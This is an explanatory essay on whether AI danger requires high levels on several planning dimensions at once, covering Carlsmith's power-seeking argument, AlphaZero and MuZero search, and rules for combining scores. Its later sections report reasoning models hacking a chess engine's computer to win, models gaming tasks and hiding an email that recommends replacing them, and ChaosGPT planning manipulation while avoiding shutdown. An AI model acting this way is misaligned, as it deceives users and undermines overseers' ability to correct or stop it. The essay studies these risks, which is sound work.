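# Whether dangerous AI must score high on several planning dimensions at once

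## What the planning dimensions are and how they might combine

AI systems that plan differ in how far ahead they look, how many alternatives they examine, how much of the world they take into account and what they are able to do. A system can be strong in one respect and weak in the others. A chess engine examines millions of positions before it moves, but its model of the world contains only the board, the pieces and the rules. An assistant that runs on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text) may have access to a browser, a mailbox and a company's files but still lose track of a plan after a few steps.

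Whether such lopsided systems could be dangerous depends on how these respects, or planning dimensions, combine. The danger is mainly loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. On the conjunctive view, a system is dangerous only if it reaches a sufficient level on every dimension, so one low level keeps it safe. On the compensatory view, a very high level on one dimension can make up for a low level on another. The conjunctive view implies that developers can safely let a system grow very capable as long as they hold one dimension down. If that view is wrong, the system could become dangerous despite the low level.

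### Agentic planning and strategic awareness

Much of the concern about loss of control rests on an argument about planning. Power, in the sense of resources, influence or freedom from shutdown, helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well enough and understands enough about the world would have an incentive to gain and keep it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out this argument in six premises. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 per cent, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. His first premise describes systems with three properties.

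One is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. He does not require human-level ability at every task.

Another is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of the world to predict the results of different actions, and picks those whose expected results rate highly by the traveller's own criteria. A machine qualifies if it does something close enough to this that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it works this way, even if its algorithm doesn't have exactly those parts. By this standard, DeepMind's board-game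 programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero are agentic planners, and so, as far as he understands them, are various self-driving cars, but thermostats and forest fires are not. He leaves AlphaStar open because it carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game StarCraft but may or may not represent their distant consequences. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it produces the plan to promote some objective it has.

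The remaining property is strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A rough test is whether the system could match a human at answering questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, though he has not investigated them. As he understands it, they combine long-range route-finding on a sparse map with short-range predictions of traffic, and neither bears on questions of power. The system must also use what it knows in its planning, so a language model could contain a sophisticated account of its own shutdown and still lack strategic awareness if its plans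 did not draw on that account.

Carlsmith also lists what he does not assume, and several items bear on systems that are strong on some dimensions and weak on others. A system's objectives need not be long-term, simple or constant. The system need not plan all the time; it may start only when someone gives it a task. It need not have any particular opportunities to act, so a system that can only answer questions may count as a planner. A planner can also consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself.

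It is less clear than it first appears how strictly he means the three properties. He writes that he errs on the side of making the capability threshold "necessary" rather than "sufficient" for risk, so some systems that pass it might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He has yet to hear of a threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists. He makes no such remark about planning and strategic awareness, but they play a similar role, because they describe the kind of thinking a system needs for the argument about the usefulness of power to bear on what it does.

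### Four dimensions and two horizons

Carlsmith's properties are mostly conditions that a system either meets or fails, although he notes that strategic awareness comes in degrees. Comparing an engine with an assistant requires scales rather than pass-or-fail conditions.

Search effort is how many candidate plans a system examines, and how thoroughly, before it acts. Breadth of world model is how much of the real world, including people and its own situation, the system can represent when it plans. Strategic awareness lies towards the upper end of this scale. Range of action is what the system can do, from choosing a move in a game to using the internet.

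The fourth dimension, horizon, has two easily confused senses. One is the horizon of concern, which is how far into the future outcomes count in a system's choices. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* classifies agents in this sense in its section *Planning Horizon*. The lowest category is an agent that does not consider the future at all. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and is called greedy or myopic if it looks only one step ahead. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead until it reaches its goal, however many steps that takes, and ignores whatever comes afterwards. An infinite-horizon planner plans on going on forever. The textbook's example is the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over, whose work is never finished. This module is not a plausible threat to human control despite its infinite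 horizon, because it deals only with the robot's legs and the ground.

The horizon of competence is the length of the longest task the system can complete reliably, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) suggest a very similar practical measure of how complex a goal an agent can handle, which compares the length of the tasks it performs reliably with typical human effort. Organisations that test AI systems now publish such task lengths.

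A system can have a long horizon of competence without a long horizon of concern, or the reverse. An assistant might finish a week's worth of programming without giving any weight to what happens after the job ends. Another system might weigh outcomes decades away but go wrong within ten minutes of starting work on them. The distinction matters for safety because developers influence the two horizons in different ways. Customers pay for longer tasks, so commercial pressure increases competence, whereas the horizon of concern depends on which outcomes training rewarded.

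Carlsmith's conditions are strict about only one of these dimensions, since strategic awareness requires a broad world model. He sets no minimum for the horizon of concern or for range of action, and he requires only as much search effort as a system needs for advanced capability or for planning at all. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, restates his argument but replaces agentic planning with goal-directedness, which some systems will show by pursuing goals "consistently over long time periods". She notes that her claims are closely related to his premises but not identical. A short horizon would exclude a system from her version of the argument but not from his.

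### Other scales of agency

Other researchers have also broken agency down into parts, usually to regulate it. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, "especially in combination", rather than defining an agent. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between. The other two are goal-directedness and long-term planning. They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, follows the links and writes up the results, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues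 class them as autonomous but without agency. The phrase "especially in combination" suggests that the characteristics reinforce one another, but it leaves open whether a system that lacks one of them altogether can still have a great deal of agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade actual systems on four scales, each from 0 to 5: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal impact on the surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks a system can handle).

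| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are from earlier years, and current assistants would score higher, but the profiles are still instructive. Efficacy corresponds roughly to range of action, goal complexity to the horizon of competence, and generality to breadth of world model. No scale measures search effort, AlphaGo's one extreme strength, so that strength is almost invisible in its profile, which is that of a weak agent in a small world. The two language models show how much a profile depends on the setting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools around it. A low range of action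 reflects how a system has been deployed, and a new software connection can change it in an afternoon.

Agency and intelligence may also be separable. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat them as separate properties and measure agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They propose measuring these properties from a language model's internal activity and reducing them where the stakes are high, with legal limits as a last resort. They have not yet tested the method across domains and types of agent. If an AI must score high on several dimensions at once to be dangerous, a regulator could limit one of the others, such as agency, and leave intelligence alone.

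The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, locates the main danger in the "triple-intersection" of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Under his proposal, developers who combine all three would face strict liability for harm, while those who build more limited and controllable systems would get legal safe harbours. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to risk, instead lets a high level on one dimension make up for a middling level on another. High autonomy moves a system towards a stricter tier even when its capability alone would put it in a milder one.

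### Three ways of combining levels

To state the disagreement exactly, let *h*, *s*, *m* and *a* be a system's levels of horizon, search effort, world model and range of action, each between 0 and 1. Three simple rules each combine the four numbers into one.

- The minimum is the lowest of the four levels. This is the conjunctive view in its pure form.
- The product multiplies the levels. Its fourth root, (*h* × *s* × *m* × *a*)^(1/4), is the geometric mean, which ranks systems in the same order and brings the result back to the original scale.
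- The average, (*h* + *s* + *m* + *a*) / 4, is fully compensatory. A gain of 0.2 on any dimension cancels a loss of 0.2 on any other.

The levels in the following table are invented. The horizon figure is the shorter of a system's two horizons, which already applies a minimum rule within one dimension.

| System | Horizon | Search | World model | Action | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
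| Chess engine | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Assistant with tools | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Even system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The chess engine comes last under every rule, but the order of the assistant and the even system depends on the rule. By the minimum, the even system is clearly more dangerous; by the average, the assistant is; by the geometric mean, they are almost level, with the assistant ahead in the third decimal place. Two people who agree on every fact about these systems could therefore still disagree about which one to worry about, because they combine the scores differently.

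The rules also differ in how much warning they give. Suppose developers improve the assistant's horizon from 0.3 to 0.5 and change nothing else. The average rises from 0.58 to 0.63 and the geometric mean from 0.50 to 0.57, but the minimum stays at 0.30 because search effort is still at 0.3. Once search effort also reaches 0.5, the minimum jumps to 0.50. Under a strict conjunctive rule, a system can therefore improve for years without seeming any more dangerous, then cross the danger threshold when its last weak dimension improves.

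Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a similar criticism of the minimum as a measure of general intelligence. He shows that all three rules are generalised means, a family controlled by a single exponent *p*. The formula gives the average at *p* = 1 and the geometric mean at *p* = 0, and it approaches the minimum as *p* falls without limit. He applied the family to scores that other researchers had given two language models on ten mental abilities. GPT-5 (2025) scored 58 per cent by the average and 16 per cent by the geometric mean, while its predecessor, GPT-4, scored 27 and 0 per cent.

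Fourati prefers stricter rules because abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage, so a severe gap in one ability holds back the whole system. The same could hold for planning. A long horizon is of little use to a system that cannot model what the distant future might contain. But Fourati was measuring intelligence, where a strict rule is cautious because it avoids overrating uneven systems. Applied to danger, the same rule risks underrating them, because it counts every gap as protection, and some gaps may not protect much. A system that cannot foresee ten steps can sometimes take one, look at the result and try again, in which case its range of action substitutes for a longer horizon.

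The ceiling of 1.0 on each scale matters more than it seems to. With the other three levels at 0.1, it limits the chess engine's geometric mean to 0.18. Search effort has no natural ceiling, however, since an operator can always add computers. If the search scale has no limit, the engine matches the even system's score of 0.50 under the average once its search level reaches 1.7. Under the geometric mean it needs 62.5, and under the minimum no amount of search is enough. Halving one of the engine's other levels doubles the search it needs under the geometric mean, to 125, but a high enough search level can always compensate. The geometric mean is therefore closer to the compensatory view than its low scores for lopsided profiles suggest.

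The exception is a level of exactly 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the other finite levels are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale includes such a zero. They grade a system's efficacy by how much it can change its surroundings and by whether those surroundings are simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. For the most part, a step up in one offsets a step down in the other. A system with slight influence in the physical world gets the same grade, 3, as one with complete control of a simulation. But a system that can only observe gets 0 in every setting.

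In Fourati's figures, replacing a zero with a number close to zero changes the result substantially. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories, which should have made its geometric mean 0. But his formula replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down, so GPT-5's scores on nine other abilities raised the mean to 16 per cent.

A firm cap on danger therefore needs either a minimum rule or a score of exactly zero, which is harder to find than a low score. The chess engine's model contains no people. If that earns it 0.1 for world model, enough search could in principle make up the shortfall, but if it earns 0, no amount of search could. Even a program that produces only text, and so appears to do nothing, can score above zero for range of action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because people read its answers and act on them.

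Their profiles also allow a check on actual systems, although they do not combine the grades into one score. The grades are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, and a 3 for autonomy may not equal a 3 for generality. If the grades are combined anyway, the Waymo car scores highest by the average (3.5, against 3.25 for Claude with tools) and narrowly by the geometric mean. By the minimum, Claude leads with 3 and the car drops to 2, level with ChatGPT-3.5. Whether it makes sense to call a self-driving car the most dangerous of the four systems depends on the kind of danger meant.

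### Accident, misuse and loss of control

In an accident, a system does damage through malfunction or bad design, without anyone intending it. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the system helps. In a loss of control, the system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this last kind of harm with a plane crash or a reactor meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also work against the people trying to contain it. He argues that systems that do not seek power can also cause great harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and that they do not try to keep that power once people step in.

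An accident needs very little planning. A self-driving car that misjudges a crossing can kill someone even if it has no model of politics, shutdown or its own existence. The danger depends on the car's range of action and how quickly a person can intervene, so a ranking that puts the Waymo car first is reasonable for accidents. That ranking is not reasonable for loss of control if Carlsmith is right that such cars lack strategic awareness, because a car that cannot represent its own shutdown cannot plan to prevent it.

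When a person misuses an AI system, they can supply whatever the system lacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) groups the ways an AI system could act on a civilisational scale under five headings: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. It adds that these are "not a checklist", since a path to catastrophe can do without some of them. A person who wants to cause harm could get help from a system that does almost nothing on its own, and a single act could be grave enough to matter even if the system did not run for long or plan with much skill. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same language models do as chatbots. Giving a model tools can therefore increase its compliance with harmful requests as well as its means of doing harm.

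The conjunctive and compensatory views differ partly because they address different dangers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lets autonomy outweigh modest capability because autonomy multiplies the consequences of "any single misuse or malfunction". Aguirre, who requires high levels on three dimensions at once, mainly fears systems that nobody can control. He accepts that powerful tools without that combination would still be highly disruptive, but thinks people could govern their risks as they govern those of other technologies.

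For loss of control, the system has to do the planning itself, at least once people try to stop it. This is the best reason to think a low level on one dimension might protect against loss of control even though it doesn't protect against misuse. But misuse can turn into loss of control, as when a user orders an agent to copy itself to other computers and resist shutdown, then has second thoughts and cannot call it off. How far it goes then depends on the agent's own horizon, search effort, world model and range of action.

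## Chess and Go engines that search deeply

A chess engine scores extremely high on search effort and low on every other planning dimension, so it is the simplest test of whether search can make up for a narrow view of the world. The best-documented example is AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules and had it learn by playing against itself, starting with random moves (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, *Science*, 2018). After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program.

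### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a simulator with a neural network. The simulator applies the rules of the game to work out the position after any move. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates how the game will end. The probabilities serve as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. Training pushed the estimate towards the actual results of the games, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. It also pushed the probabilities towards the moves that the search had ranked highest.

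AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The search runs many simulations, each of which follows one line of play and usually adds one new position to the tree. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took 40 milliseconds in chess (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

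A simulation begins with selection. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which uses a similar search and the same constants for board games. They give the score of move *a* in position *s* as:

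*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)) × *c*(*s*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value, between 0 and 1, of the simulations that have taken the move. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the network's first guess. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the simulations that have taken the move, and *N*(*s*) counts those that have taken any move from the position. The factor *c*(*s*) equals 1.25 + log((*N*(*s*) + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays close to 1.25 until *N*(*s*) reaches the thousands.

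The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. In an example with invented numbers, 100 simulations have passed through a position with two moves. Move A has 80 visits, an average value of 0.60 and a first guess of 0.6. Move B has 20 visits, an average of 0.50 and a first guess of 0.4. A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.74, so the next simulation tries B even though A has done better. If B's average stays at 0.50, the search returns to A after six more visits to B.

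In the next step, expansion, the simulator works out the new position, and the program adds it to the tree with a visit count of zero for each move available from it. The network then evaluates the position by estimating the game's result, unless the game is already over, in which case the simulator supplies the actual result. Older versions of the method estimated the result by playing random moves to the end of the game, but AlphaZero relies on its network.

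Finally, the program backs the value up the tree, updating the average of every move on the path it took. If the 21st simulation through move B returns 0.71, B's average rises from 0.50 to 0.51. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In one game against Stockfish, Silver and colleagues recorded the tree at intervals between 100 and a million simulations. At move 30, AlphaZero considered the pawn move c6 but eventually played d5.

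AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost only 6. Silver and colleagues report that it also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined roughly one ten-thousandth as many positions. Stockfish scored positions by features that strong players and programmers had designed. It used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best play by both sides and skips any branch it can prove inferior. Since 2020, Stockfish has also used a neural network to evaluate positions, so the two designs have partly converged. According to VentureBeat, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis told reporters that a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision.

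*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, adds that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero when given 30 times as much thinking time as its opponent. In chess, then, search and judgement can each make up for a lack of the other, but both improve only the choice of a chess move.

### The engine's profile

| Dimension | Level | In AlphaZero's chess version |
|---|---|---|
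| Horizon | Short | Outcomes count until the game ends; the longest task is one game |
| Search effort | Extreme | About 60,000 positions per second |
| Breadth of world model | Very narrow | The pieces in the last eight positions, the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and two move counts |
| Range of action | Very narrow | One of 4,672 encodable moves, minus the illegal ones |

The figure of 4,672 comes from multiplying 64 starting squares by 73 ways of moving a piece. The inputs are also fully listed, and none of them describes a person. Even the opponent in the search tree is the same network choosing moves for the other side. DeepMind used a general training method but trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the chess copy has learned nothing about Go.

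AlphaZero has a long planning horizon within a game, and it sometimes sacrificed pieces for an advantage that came much later. But its value estimate covers only the result of the current game, so it gives no weight to anything that happens afterward.

### Why more search only improves the chess

A chess or Go engine's plan is a sequence of moves. A simulator computes the positions that each sequence leads to, and the engine searches for the sequence with the best estimated result. Doubling the computing power lets the engine examine more sequences, but doesn't add to the moves it can make or the positions the simulator can represent. No sequence of chess moves leads, in the simulator, to a position in which the engine controls a second computer or an operator reaches for the off switch.

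Even unlimited search would only make a chess engine a perfect chess player. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this kind of tree search converges on the minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. Once an engine played perfectly, more computing power would not change its moves.

Under the geometric mean, enough search could make up for the engine's other weaknesses, but only if its world model scored above zero. For loss of control, the world model should score exactly zero, because nothing the engine searches over is relevant to control.

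An operator might plan to switch AlphaZero off after move 40 of a game that it would win on move 45. A human player who knew about such a plan would take a quicker win if one were available. AlphaZero would play as usual, because its search tree has no branch in which the game stops early. It could choose the moves that win sooner, but its model contains no reason to prefer them, so it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

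A chess engine is weaker evidence for the conjunctive view than it first appears. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three separate ways to make an AI system less dangerous: give it knowledge of only one specialised field, narrow the scope of its actions, or let it plan only over a short horizon. A chess engine has all three limits, so its safety cannot show whether one alone would be enough.

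The shutdown example suggests that AlphaZero is harmless mainly because its knowledge is narrow. Suppose an engineer gave it a longer horizon, so that it optimized for results in all its future games. Shutdown would then interfere with that goal, but the program would still have no way to represent shutdown. Or suppose the engineer connected its output to a computer's command line. Unless someone retrained it, the program would keep sending chess moves. Even with both a longer horizon and a wider range of action, it would remain harmless as long as its model covered only the board.

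On range of action, Bengio and colleagues also note that a system confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who interact with it. This applies to chess engines too, since people watch their games and learn from them, and a long game contains enough moves to spell out a message. But the engine chooses moves by their effect on the simulated board, so although it might influence people by accident, it cannot search for moves that would influence them in a useful way.

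The points above concern loss of control rather than misuse. A player can use an engine to cheat in a tournament, and specialised systems in fields that confer more power than chess let their users do more harm.

### Faulty simulators and learned models

The argument depends on what the simulator contains, so errors in the simulator could create exceptions. A programming mistake might let a piece make an illegal move, or count a lost position as a win. Search is good at finding such mistakes because it selects for high values, whether or not the advantage is real. Silver and colleagues described a milder version of the problem in 2017. Alpha-beta search passes the largest evaluation errors up to the top of the tree, whereas AlphaZero averages evaluations, which tends to cancel the errors out.

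If the mistake exists only in the simulator, more search makes the engine worse, because its plans rely on moves or wins that the real game does not allow. If the software that runs the match has the same mistake, the engine may win by exploiting it. This would look like cheating to an observer, although the engine's simulator treats the play as legal.

A flaw in match software could also let an engine cause harm outside the game. For example, a certain sequence of legal moves might crash the opponent's computer, and the match might then count as a win. An engine whose simulator reproduced this behaviour could find the sequence by search and damage a real computer. This accident might be expensive, but it would not by itself lead to a loss of control, because the engine would treat the crash as just another winning position. To use the crash to gain power, the engine would also need to represent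 what else the computer could do, who might repair it and how they might respond, and the flaw would not give it that model of the world.

The same reasoning is harder to apply to MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues designed to search using a model learned from experience instead of a simulator of the rules. One network turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers. Another takes the hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts the best actions and the final value. Training requires only that the predicted actions, values and rewards be accurate, so the hidden state can represent anything that helps the predictions and need not match the true state of the game.

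An inspector can read the rules AlphaZero uses and confirm that they contain no operator. MuZero learns its model, so the inspector has to argue from the training data instead. A model trained only on boards and moves has received no information from which it could learn about an operator. This is still a good argument, but it depends on someone knowing what went into the training.

MuZero's search is also less tightly bound by the rules. The program blocks illegal moves in the current position, so the move it plays is legal, but it doesn't block them in the simulated positions further down the tree. Its search can also continue past the end of the game. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this causes little trouble because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

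The effect of giving MuZero more search varied widely between games. In Go, its learned model performed as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator even with ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search used in training. Across 57 Atari video games, its scores rose only slightly with more search, levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and then declined a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate for the video games.

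He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this inaccuracy in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted with those the real game would give. The models were less accurate for ways of playing that differed more from the one that had produced the training data. Planning still improved the programs' results, partly because the network's first guesses steered the search towards actions that the model predicted well.

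Search that uses a learned model is still limited by that model's training. In situations unlike those it was trained on, the model's predictions get worse, and the extra search goes into plans that may not work. This is evidence that search depends on the quality of the world model, as the conjunctive view requires. It is less reassuring for systems other than game engines. Schrittwieser and colleagues present MuZero as a step towards planning in real-world settings that have no perfect simulator. If the same search method were applied to data about companies, computers and people, its model would include the system's operators, and more search could then matter a great deal.

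### AlphaGo with and without tree search

Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed his report, disagreed over whether tree search is what makes an engine a planner. Carlsmith had suggested that a fixed network, in which information passes once from input to output, could in principle do the kind of thinking people do when they plan a trip. Garfinkel replied by comparing AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, with and without tree search. The version with tree search simulates the consequences of different moves to choose better ones, while the other plays whatever move its network already favours.

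Garfinkel sees the important difference as the ability of the version with tree search to improve its decision without learning anything new. A chess player can do this by imagining how a game might go and finding a better move than their first idea. An operator can likewise give AlphaGo more time to search, but the bare network has no equivalent setting. Garfinkel accepted that a single pass through a network might contain some planning in a looser sense. But planning tends to take many sequential steps. The number of layers in a network limits how many steps it can perform, and he thought eight layers were far too few.

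Another participant in the discussion argued that a large enough network, with enough training, would end up doing something like search internally, but Garfinkel doubted it. MuZero's results offer some support to both. It did well on the Atari games even with a single simulation, which means it chose moves from the network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. This shows that a network can produce many of the moves that search would find, but it doesn't show that the network simulates anything to find them.

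Carlsmith answered by separating two kinds of planning. In the looser kind, something like a simulation helps determine what the system does. In the stricter kind, which he took to be Garfinkel's, the simulation also leaves the system with a better policy for the next time it meets the same situation. This is stricter than Garfinkel's own example implies. An AlphaGo that discarded its search tree after each move would gain nothing from meeting the same position twice, yet Garfinkel counted it as a planner because it could improve its choice by thinking for longer.

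Carlsmith agreed that the stricter kind is more dangerous, because a system that improves its own policy without new data is more likely to behave unexpectedly. But he cared more about the looser kind. He thought the argument that planners will seek power works best when a system's simulations show that power would help. A new model that runs better simulations than its predecessors might be the first whose simulations show this, even if it never changes its own policy.

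He also considered whether an adjustable search setting might be dangerous in itself. He wrote that a system is considerably more worrying if people can make it more capable by turning up a single setting, although he regarded this as a separate matter from the two kinds of planning. Part of the worry is that developers may find a system safe with 800 simulations per decision, and a user may then run it with 80,000. Even without retraining or new information, its search would then reach plans that it never reached during the test. For AlphaZero, the only result is better chess. In a system with a broad world model, the additional plans might include ways of interfering with people, so a test at one setting would not guarantee safety at another.

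### Language models with access to the engine's computer

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer it ran on. The engine only played chess, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, exploited this access instead of relying on their chess.

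The models had the same goal as AlphaZero and were far weaker at chess, but they could represent their opponent as a program running on a computer and could act on that computer. They could therefore plan to interfere with the game, which AlphaZero can never do. The two kinds of system differ in too many other ways, including their training, for the comparison to isolate the effect of having a broader model of the world. But it does show that a system can look for ways to win beyond the board without being very strong at chess.

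One chess experiment is also narrow evidence for a general tendency. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) call the chess study a toy setting. To test for similar behaviour more widely, they built eight other tasks in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a model had to answer a set of questions, but the file for one question was empty, and the automatic check would accept any answer in the right format. In another, an email assistant sorted a user's messages, one of which recommended replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers compared how often the assistant hid this message with how often it hid a similar one about a different product.

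Every leading model tested sometimes exploited the task in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Letting a model give up on a task, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it. The researchers chose exploits that needed little skill, so the results measure the models' willingness to take a shortcut more than their ability to find a difficult one. Inventing an answer to a missing question is also very different from seeking power. The email task is closer to power-seeking because it requires the assistant to recognise a threat to its own role, and no chess position can contain such a threat.

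Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested something close to Carlsmith's adjustable setting. Many reasoning models let the user set how much they reason before they act, which is roughly comparable to setting the number of simulations in a tree search. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low setting allowed 2,480 tokens (units of text, often parts of words) and the high setting 16,000. All six models in this comparison exploited their tasks more often on the high setting.

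The effect was weak, though. In three of the six cases the margins of error overlapped, and every model had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models also exploited tasks at least as often without reasoning as with it. Extra reasoning can apparently lead a model either to find a shortcut or to reject one. Training had a clearer effect. In four pairs of models, the version with additional reasoning training exploited tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without it.

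A developer could try to make a language model as safe as a chess engine by letting it send only legal chess moves. Its safety would then depend entirely on that restriction, because the model would still encode information about computers and operators. If someone reconnected it to a command line, it would regain its other options, whereas AlphaZero connected to a command line could still send only one of its 4,672 moves.

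## Assistants with many tools and weak planning

A language-model assistant with many tools has a broad model of the world and a wide range of action but plans poorly, which is almost the reverse of a chess engine. If a low level on one dimension is enough to keep a system safe, these assistants should have been safe while their planning was poor. Since 2023, one such program has achieved almost nothing when its user ordered it to destroy humanity, but agents given ordinary jobs have done real damage.

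### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, one of the first widely used programs to turn a language model into an agent. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program sends the goals and a record of recent steps to a language model, which returns some reasoning and a proposed action. The program then carries out the action, adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

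According to *DANA* (2024), which proposes a different agent design, Auto-GPT writes a list of tasks and works through it, splitting any task it cannot finish at once into smaller ones. It can search Google, manage files, and write and run Python code. It uses saved files as memory because the language model keeps nothing between requests.

Within about a week of Auto-GPT's release, an anonymous programmer modified it to make ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: wiping out humanity, ruling the world, spreading chaos, controlling people through manipulation, and living forever. It ran in "continuous mode", so it would keep going until it met its goals. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and could browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other agents.

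Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* reports that ChaosGPT then searched for the most destructive weapons. It found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It started another agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to Google. By the end of the first video, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

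In a second video, ChaosGPT changed its approach. According to its written reasoning, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, destroying humanity might take power and resources it did not have, so it would start by manipulating people on Twitter. It also wrote that it should stay within the law and avoid the notice of authorities who might shut it down. Its account eventually gathered about 10,000 followers, most of whom Harrison Dupré took to be spectators.

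This reasoning is close to what Carlsmith's argument predicts, since it treats power as useful for the goal and shutdown as an obstacle. But it hardly affected what ChaosGPT did. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* points out that ChaosGPT planned to hide its intentions and then tweeted that the masses were easily swayed, with hashtags about domination and control. Carlsmith's argument requires a system to use what it knows about power when it plans, and ChaosGPT barely did.

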